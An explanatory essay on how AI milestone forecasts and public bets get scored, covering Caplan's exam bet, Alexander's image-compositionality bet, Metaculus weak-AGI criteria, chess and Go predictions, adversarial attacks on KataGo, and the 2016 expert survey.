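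Barnett thought Caplan was expecting too much when he reacted to the program's D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalled that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. Caplan, however, was comparing the program with his students and with its publicity.

About three months after the first test, the newer model GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and admitted that "Base rates have clearly failed me". He first suspected that GPT-4 had done well because its training data included his blog post about the exam. Friends assured him that it didn't, but he checked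 anyway by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a brand-new course, which had no earlier exams to learn from. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the best mark of all, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published on April 3, 2023.

He named a specific doubt, tested it and accepted the result. He could instead have said that exams are a poor measure of understanding. One reader had already objected to the bet, arguing that passing exams isn't economically useful.

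Caplan admitted that his forecast was wrong but did not concede the bet. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing what he would have to repay. A year later, Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described him as unbeaten in more than 20 public bets. His settled bets at that point showed no mistake about AI, though he had announced one within months of making the bet.

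Barnett had himself been sceptical in 2022, when he and Tamay Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by the start of 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as well as an olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, nearly three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu followed on December 23.

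Barnett also said that several of the milestones were weaker than he had realised. He now thought that an MMLU score of 80% wouldn't show high competence in any subject, and that most problems in one of the mathematics benchmarks needed little insight. This sounds like raising the standard after losing, but he paid up and blamed himself for not looking at the benchmarks properly. After making the offer in 2022, while the milestones were still unmet, he had also written that there was "a huge gap" between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

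He then gave separate dates for a loose and a strict reading of artificial general intelligence. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for one that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. Weak tests still provided some evidence about the stronger ability, enough to bring his date for it forward by more than two decades.

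People who bet in public and write about losing are probably more willing than most to admit a mistake, so we can't infer from these cases how common it is to raise the standard. But some sceptics do keep to the standard they set in writing. Christiano, for example, also conceded after the olympiad gold.

A bet about AI pictures shows that a clear win can leave open whether AI has the ability being tested. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that within three years AI would master image compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls that the best-known image generator of the time failed at requests such as a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. By June 2025 AI could draw the pictures that the bet specified. Gary Marcus, in *Scott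 Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had strong grounds to say he had won the specifics, but denied that this settled a decades-old problem. Marcus hadn't been a party to the bet, so he had never accepted those pictures as the test. The commenter also thought the terms were too generous, because only the AI's best attempt at each picture counted, but had noticed this shortly after making the bet and hadn't tried to pull out.

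## The case for scoring only what was written

The commenter in that bet, who posts as Vitor, thought he had agreed to bad terms but kept to them, as anyone who holds the third view of early arrivals would expect him to. On this view, a forecast is a claim about its stated criteria. The milestone has arrived if and only if an event satisfies those criteria, regardless of how disappointing the event looks or how impressive AI has otherwise become.

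The main argument for scoring only what was written is that it's hard to establish afterward what a forecaster meant. Someone who says "I meant something harder" after learning the outcome may be remembering a real intention or one formed in hindsight, and often can't tell which. Group forecasts make this harder. About 1,800 people have given Metaculus a date for the first "weakly general AI". They presumably pictured different machines, so their median can't be a forecast about any one of those machines. The question's wording is the only thing they had in common, though some of them may not have read past the title.

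Without written criteria, there may be nothing to score. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), found the same gap in the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report makes forecasts for the next 12 months and grades those from the previous year. The grading is strict, and a forecast with several conditions has to satisfy all of them. Of the previous ten forecasts, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. But the last of the nine new ones is just "AGI 2027". Lee contrasts it with the forecast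 of a panel of experts and superforecasters who worked from a definition: AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. Their median date was 2050. Until Benaich defines "AGI", nobody can tell whether the 23-year difference reflects a disagreement about AI or about the word.

### What precision costs

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Making a question precise enough to have a clear verdict tends to move it away from what people wanted to know. Barnett and Besiroglu, for example, were arguing with people who expected AGI soon, and ended up betting partly on multiple-choice exams. Even so, Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, calls well-designed tournaments "powerful tools for answering otherwise impossible-to-answer questions".

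A forecaster can reduce this drawback by writing down a modest and an ambitious version of the same prediction in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* scores such pairs. One ambitious version was that AI, given a one-paragraph prompt, would make an original text adventure with ten hours of play that was as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an existing game. Two AI models that helped with the judging agreed that this hadn't happened. They rated a weaker prediction about games as probably true, because several games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the forecaster suspected that most of those had needed more human help than the criteria allowed. Writing both versions down prevents arguments about which one the forecaster meant, but the standard "as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*" is relevant partly because it depends on somebody's taste, which also makes it less rigorous.

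Another approach is to combine several precise tests and hope that only a system with the intended capability can pass them all.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put a question of this kind to Metaculus's users. An early version of the text, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a system that can:

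- reliably pass a Turing test, a typed conversation with judges, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on Winograd sentences, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

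One unified system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or name the objects it sees in the game. This clause is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs combined into one. Other parts of the text are more lenient. Developers can offer a "confident credible statement" instead of a demonstration, and the question's author and two AI experts of his choice settle disagreements by majority vote.

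In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted every test except the video game as met. The mathematics result is hard to dispute now that AI has won olympiad gold. However, the early wording also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, which hardly anyone could verify for a model trained on much of the internet. A later wording omits the limit, so even people who score only what was written have to choose a version. The Turing test is more doubtful, because Metaculus's administrators interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

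That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player searches a pyramid for keys while avoiding traps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms, so an AI could beat the level and still fail the test. Specialised search programs can reach every room, but one of them, Go-Explore, can't sit an exam and is also too slow. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that it reached every room in 62% of runs, and that the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, that would be about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit.

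Bettors saw early that these clauses would matter. One bettor in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no" specifically because of the game and unified-system clauses.

The game mattered, though, because learning a game by exploring it was still a real gap in what AI could do. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. By September, AGI Society reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the same model finishing a three-dimensional puzzle game at a cost of $571. A model that can do this could probably explore 24 rooms of a much older game if somebody set it the task. So since about September 2026, the date of the last test has probably depended more on whether anyone runs it than on what AI can do.

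The forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The Decoder reported the median in 2023 and the one from about a year before, and Metaculus pages show the later ones:

| When people were forecasting | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| About 2022 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

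In July 2026 the forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029.

Between 2023 and July 2026, AI improved enormously, yet the median forecast date moved 20 months later. That makes more sense if many people were forecasting when somebody would get round to the last test than if they were forecasting an ability. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander quotes a highly ranked Metaculus forecaster who was already "more concerned with whether any given AI will do all these tests" than with whether one could.

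Combining tests also pushes the date back, because the question resolves only when AI passes the last of them. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an even chance of passing each of the four tests by 2030. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all four by then is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. To have an even chance of passing all four, AI would need about an 84% chance on each. The tests aren't independent, since a better model helps with several of them, so the true figure is between 6% and 50%. But the median date for the whole set will usually be later than the median date for any single test, and one neglected test can delay it by years.

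A scorer who follows the criteria must conclude that the forecasters of 2023 were too optimistic, because January 2026 passed without the criteria being met. Someone who cares about the ability itself might conclude that they were too pessimistic. The researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4, which came out in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it matched a well-educated teenager at nearly any short intellectual task. He noted that Metaculus's criteria for weak AGI were stronger.

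Metaculus also has a harder question about "general AI", which requires a system to build a Lego set, pass programming interviews and answer expert-level questions in every field. The complaint about this question is that its criteria are too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small betting market, the probability was 76% that the system that met the criteria would not deserve to be called AGI.

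### A bet that needed a judge

People can also disagree about whether an event satisfies criteria they have all read. Alexander's bet with Vitor began with two much broader statements. Alexander had guessed that image generators' trouble with complex requests would go away "with a few months of future research". Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a fully general AI. For the bet, they settled on five pictures, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and allowed the AI ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, at least one attempt was correct "in every particular" for three of the five. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

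Three months later Alexander claimed the win in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, though he called the last only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer". His readers objected. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge labels data for AI developers, had his staff grade the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

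Chen's team graded newer models in January 2024. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* describes the requirement as a scene that is "perfectly correct", and the better model, DALL-E 3, met it on two of the five prompts. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people had put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023 at 90%. They knew the prompts, the standard and the judge's name, but still misjudged how strict he would be.

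At the end of 2024, Google's Imagen 3 probably met the terms of Alexander's image bet. A reader gave it four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander gave it three but couldn't reach Chen to confirm. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five pictures correctly on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

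On the loosest reading, AI could do this before the two men made the bet, since Google had announced Imagen in May 2022. On the strict reading, AI took between two and a half and three years. Alexander won either way, because both dates fall within the deadline. But in 2022 he presented the result as more evidence that AI progresses faster than expected, and the strict reading supports that claim much less. It also makes his original guess of a few months too optimistic.

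Judging can also fail because nobody does it. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* reports that the person responsible for many overdue AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks but had not done so eighteen months later.

### Where the three views part

A competent judge can use written criteria to settle whether a forecast date was right, but not how much a milestone's early arrival shows about AI. That depends on the answers to four further questions, which matter in different ways under each of the three views.

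Vitor made his "AI-complete" remark before the bet, so it supports people who think the picture test was too weak and counts against the charge that sceptics about the pictures raised their standard only after losing. Someone who scores only the bet's criteria would set the remark aside, because Vitor later accepted five pictures as the test.

If critics only raised the standard, success on the bet should survive ordinary changes in conditions. Marcus thought the bet was a bad test because developers can train a model on prompts that have been public for years. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. But it correctly drew a nightclub scene he requested, in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. That scene is about as complicated as the pictures in the bet,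 and memorising the bet's prompts wouldn't explain the model's success with it. His few informal trials suggest that the model struggled more with the number of details than with new requests as such. None of this affects who won if only the written criteria count.

None of Metaculus's four tests involves real work, so a high score may not carry over to it. Coding agents were a commercial success by late 2025, when the *Montezuma's Revenge* test was still unmet, so a milestone can arrive after the useful ability as well as before it. If a system scores high but does little useful work, that is evidence that the test was weak, provided the forecasters had useful work in mind.

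The sooner the stronger ability followed, the less the argument over definitions matters. The pictures that satisfied Gwern came less than three years after the ones that Chen's staff rejected. On the broader ability to combine any set of elements correctly, Marcus has predicted in writing that people will still easily find requests that defeat these systems at the end of 2027.

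## Chess and Go

People forecast a computer chess champion for about forty years before there was one, and several wrote down what they thought it would prove. Readers can use those texts to check what the forecasters meant without relying on anyone's memory.

### What a chess champion was supposed to prove

Herbert Simon published his ten-year forecast in a 1958 paper with Allen Newell. According to AGIRecord, a catalogue of failed AI forecasts, it predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". The forecast didn't specify how the program would work or what else it could do. An acquaintance of Simon's, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembered laughing at the forecast because they knew "too much about chess".

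In another 1958 paper, *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that somebody might instead find a device that played excellent chess by methods quite unlike ours, as the wheel is unlike the leg. Such a device would be worth having, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how people think. They saw nothing of the kind in sight.

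In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat anyone. Programs that could do so might one day exist, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and one might say that it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. He called this a personal opinion that might change as AI developed. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, said something similar in 1989. According to Hoekenga, in *Mind over Machine*, he thought that a machine able to beat the champion could also write the best plays.

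For chess, then, there is good evidence that people meant more than winning. They said so in print years before it happened.

### What Deep Blue was

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its makers had tuned for chess. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in February 1996, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used that match to look back at Hofstadter's forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that Deep Blue "knows astonishingly little about chess". It could only produce very good moves, and couldn't say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

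Judged only on the world chess title, the 1958 forecast was 29 years too early. Hofstadter's forecast had no date, but Deep Blue refuted it by beating the world champion while being able to play only chess. Davis considered Hofstadter's forecast "thoroughly disproved" even before the 1997 match, by a program that could beat almost anyone and was built on "the narrowest possible principles". Newell, Shaw and Simon had linked successful chess machines to the core of human intellect, after mentioning and setting aside the possibility that a machine might play well by methods unlike a human's, as a wheel differs from a leg. Deep Blue looked a lot like such a machine.

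Chess is a well-documented case of a milestone that was narrower than people had meant. Computers still reached it three decades later than its most famous forecasters predicted, so narrower milestones don't always arrive early. If Deep Blue doesn't count, the 1958 forecast was even further off, because the kind of program the forecasters hoped for took longer still.

For people forecasting in 1996, though, Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov came early. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that after Kasparov won the first match, 15 months earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

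### Did the critics change their minds?

Hofstadter's reaction to the first game that Deep Blue won is probably the most quoted example of the AI effect. A February 1996 New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it didn't, and that a player could bypass deep thinking just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

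In 1979 Hofstadter expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent. By 1996 Deep Blue was close to champion level but couldn't define checkmate. It obviously lacked general intelligence, so he had to give up the idea that chess requires it. He changed his mind before the milestone was met. The Spokesman-Review reports that a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him, and Kasparov didn't lose a match until 1997. In a 2007 interview Hofstadter admitted that he wouldn't have predicted a champion beaten by "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture".

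Another part of his reaction is closer to the AI effect. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature. In 1996 he ranked it below them, because music and writing "require a soul". He valued chess less once machines had mastered it, and ranked arts they hadn't mastered above it. But he also committed himself in advance by saying he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

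McDermott used the same image as Hofstadter to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about how Deep Blue worked but disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result or a way of getting it, which no chess match could settle.

The optimists adjusted their views too. Simon admitted in 1996 that he had been wrong and hadn't understood how far brute force would carry a chess computer. But he said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless moves instead of examining everything. He thought people did the same, with a different mixture of brute force and selection. In 1958 he and his colleagues had said that a machine with very different methods would reveal little about human thought. By 1996 he described the differences as a matter of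 proportion, which let him keep more of his original hopes.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was disappointed for another reason. He thought competition had spoiled the science. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds fast. McCarthy liked the comparison. In a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match* (2010), he said computer chess had developed as if geneticists after 1910 had "organized fruit fly races" and concentrated on breeding flies that could win them. His review *AI as Sport* (1997), published a month after Deep Blue's victory, describes the win as a major sporting event and the end of a 22-year engineering effort.

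McCarthy's criticism of computer chess can't be an example of the AI effect, because he made it eight years before Deep Blue won. In a draft dated May 1989, he complained that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport. He objected that winning had stopped being a good way to learn about intelligence, but he never denied that Deep Blue was the champion.

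### The dispute over Dreyfus's match

People have also exaggerated a sceptic's claim so that a machine could refute it. In the popular story, Hubert Dreyfus said that no computer could beat even a ten-year-old at chess, and then lost to a computer himself. *MacHack Attack* gives this version of the claim. CASTAC's anthropology blog describes him as believing that a computer couldn't beat a human, "even a child".

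Dreyfus's published claims were narrower. His 1965 paper reported that a particular program had lost to a ten-year-old. According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), his later book said that in 1965 no program could yet beat an amateur. Both statements are about programs that existed at the time. In 1967 he lost to MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. His loss showed that programs had improved in two years, but it couldn't make either statement about the earlier programs false.

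The game wasn't much of a test of strength either. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and Greenblatt remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. Dreyfus's opponents still enjoyed the result. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT researcher Seymour Papert followed the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" with "Nor Can Dreyfus".

Dreyfus argued that human players notice promising parts of the board through what he called fringe consciousness. A magazine article from about 1966, quoted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*, used this idea to explain why programs, which could only count out one possible move after another, still played "a stupid game." Anyone who concluded from this that programs would stay weak was wrong, since Deep Blue became champion mainly by counting out moves. Dreyfus may still have been right about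 how people play.

### Forecasts of a Go champion

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and it is much harder to write a formula for judging who is ahead. When Deep Blue won its first game in 1996, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked in the New York Times what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited.

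Go was a sensible replacement for chess as an AI milestone because Deep Blue's methods didn't work well on it, though the change also seems to show that people raise the standard after each success.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Three earlier forecasts show how much "early" depends on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | Forecast | AlphaGo's win in March 2016 |
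|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go player, in the New York Times, 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years, maybe longer | At least 81 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, in IEEE Spectrum, 2007 | Possible within ten years | Inside the deadline, by over a year |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone, in Wired, 2014 | Maybe ten years | About eight years early |

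Requiring a win over the top-ranked player hardly changes this. Ke Jie, not Lee, was ranked first in 2016, and AlphaGo beat him in May 2017, still before Hsu's deadline and seven years before Coulom's date.

Coulom's error is the most informative because, unlike Hut, he worked in the field. He had helped to invent Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring promising moves that AlphaGo also used, and he made his prediction less than two years before AlphaGo won, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. He expected brute force like Deep Blue's to be enough, but AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself.

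The three remarks show that informed people were surprised, but they don't show what a typical Go programmer expected. They are too few to serve as a survey, and after 2016 journalists had a reason to dig out the most embarrassing forecasts.

### Whether Go forecasters meant more than winning

None of the three forecasters mentioned anything beyond winning. Hsu can't have meant more, because he expected a machine like Deep Blue to win. Coulom was answering a question about when a program would beat a top professional without a head start. The best evidence for a broader meaning is in the article that quoted Hut. Its reporter, George Johnson, wrote 19 years in advance that a computer's defeat of a Go champion would be a sign that AI was truly starting to become as good as the real thing, but this was Johnson's claim and not Hut's. So the objection that the milestone was narrower than forecasters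 meant, which held for chess, mostly fails for Go.

AlphaGo also did more than its forecasters required. In the second game against Lee it played Move 37, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as defying centuries of conventional wisdom. Professionals have since changed how they play. DeepMind then developed the approach into AlphaZero, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go from their rules alone, and MuZero, which also learned Atari video games. Deep Blue had no comparable successors outside chess. The later tasks all had a clear score, so success at them didn't prove Johnson right. But the win at Go was a much better sign of progress elsewhere than the win at chess had been.

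### Go with a human amount of practice

Some researchers wrote down a stronger version of the Go milestone, but only after AlphaGo had met the ordinary one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of AI researchers from May and June 2016, two or three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. One question was when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. According to the estimates in the question, Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo had played about a hundred million against itself, or 2,000 times as many.

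The item came too late to count against the older forecasts, but it is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence because it limits experience as well as requiring skill.

The date the 42 respondents expected depends on how one summarises their answers. Grace and colleagues give a median of 17.6 years, which means early 2034. Alexander gives 2024.5 for the same survey, and 2032 for a repeat of it in 2022. The difference probably comes from the method. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that one version of the question asked for the number of years until the task had an even chance of being feasible, and a median of those answers would give a date like Alexander's. Grace and colleagues also used a version that asked for the probability by fixed years. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so respondents with very late dates could make the result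 later. The milestone is now more than two years overdue by Alexander's estimate but has over seven years left by Grace and colleagues'.

Alexander judged the Go milestone unmet in 2023, and no program is known to have met it since. The gap shrank quickly at first. In 2017, after 4.9 million games of self-play and without learning from any human games, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. That was about 100 times as many games as Lee had played, down from 2,000 times. More recent work on efficient training doesn't settle whether the milestone has been met. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a Go program trained with 800 million simulator evaluations, but on a small 9×9 board and against older programs rather than the best professionals.

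The wording also limits the number of games but not the computing used on each. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move it played in training. A lab could use vastly more computing per game and play only 50,000 games, and its system could then satisfy the limit without learning as efficiently as a person does. Because the survey asked only about feasibility, the milestone might already count as met even if no one has done it. Few labs have had much reason to try since Go stopped being a major goal.

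### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, plays far better than AlphaGo's human opponents. In 2022, researchers found that it had a weakness that a good amateur would not have.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. It had no other special access, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

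The adversary's first successful trick was close to a technicality. Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole group. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million steps, which can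 take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a strong player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against at least four other strong Go programs.

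### The defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began mixing positions from the ring attack into its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version searching just 32 steps. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved program searching 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was Wu's, after much more training. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's own kind was to blame. They trained fresh attackers against each:

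| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer program was also weaker than KataGo to begin with, playing at about the level of the best humans.

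Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look almost the same to people and are about equally easy for them to stop, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one kept losing to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

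Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training causes it. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself seldom faces opponents who play in ways it would never choose. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

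### What "superhuman" should mean

"Superhuman" can mean that a Go program beats the best people in normal play or, more strictly, that no person can reliably beat it by any legal means. KataGo has met the looser standard for years, but as of the 2024 tests it didn't meet the stricter one, because a human expert could still repeat the attacks on versions of KataGo with added defenses.

AlphaGo probably had a similar weakness, since similarly trained programs share it, but DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, before outsiders could train an opponent against it. If so, Coulom's forecast of 2024 was eight years too late on the loose reading, but on the strict reading the milestone was still unmet that year. Nothing in his answer suggests the strict reading, however. He was asked about beating a top professional, and before 2022 hardly anyone imagined that a program could do that and still lose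 to a beginner's position. The KataGo results are therefore a poor reason to stop counting AlphaGo as early.

KataGo's losses of large groups are a good reason to be careful about what to infer from its skill at Go. A championship-level human player can see when a large group is about to be captured, and will learn from losing one. KataGo can lose the same way repeatedly because its network doesn't change between games. It is extraordinarily skilled but lacks a simple concept that beginners pick up quickly, which is the gap Chollet describes between skill and the ability to acquire it.

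Matches are also a weak way to find such gaps. Deep Blue played six games against Kasparov in 1997, and IBM never granted the rematch he asked for. AlphaGo played Lee five times. KataGo, by contrast, had been publicly available for three years, and professionals had studied with it daily, before another program found its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

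## The 32 milestones of the 2016 expert survey

The 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers about 32 tasks, including playing Go with only as much practice as a human gets. Their answers make a fairer test than the scattered remarks about chess and Go, because the organisers fixed the wording and collected the forecasts before anyone knew which tasks AI would manage first.

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the tasks were only one part of it. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, so each task drew between 24 and 52 answers.

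The survey called a task "feasible" if a top lab could do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents estimated when each task would become feasible. Anything a lab has done was therefore probably feasible about a year earlier.

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) reports that people who gave probabilities for fixed years usually implied later dates than people who named a year, although the two versions of the question should have led to the same dates. For writing a good school history essay, those who named a year gave a median of seven years, or 2023. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, or by 2036. Grace and colleagues merged the two groups' answers into one estimate of 9.6 years, or early 2026. An AI that wrote such an essay in 2023 was therefore on time by the first group's answers, three years early by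 the merged estimate, and thirteen years early by the second group's answers.

### Two scorings from 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which of the tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He compared that count with the number the experts had expected within five and a half years, to allow for the year in the definition of "feasible". He estimated that they had expected about nine tasks, and he counted ten, with a 90% range of seven to fifteen.

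Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. The score is the average, across all tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who forecasts 50% for every task scores 0.25. He rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

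The experts' score was 0.19 until Scott Alexander questioned several rulings and Levermore changed two. He stopped counting the video game StarCraft as a success for AI and started counting a task about explaining a machine's moves in computer games. His total stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21. The first change didn't affect the score, because the experts had given StarCraft 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The explanation task's score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that adds 0.025, which is two-fifths of the experts' original lead over a person who answers 50% every time.

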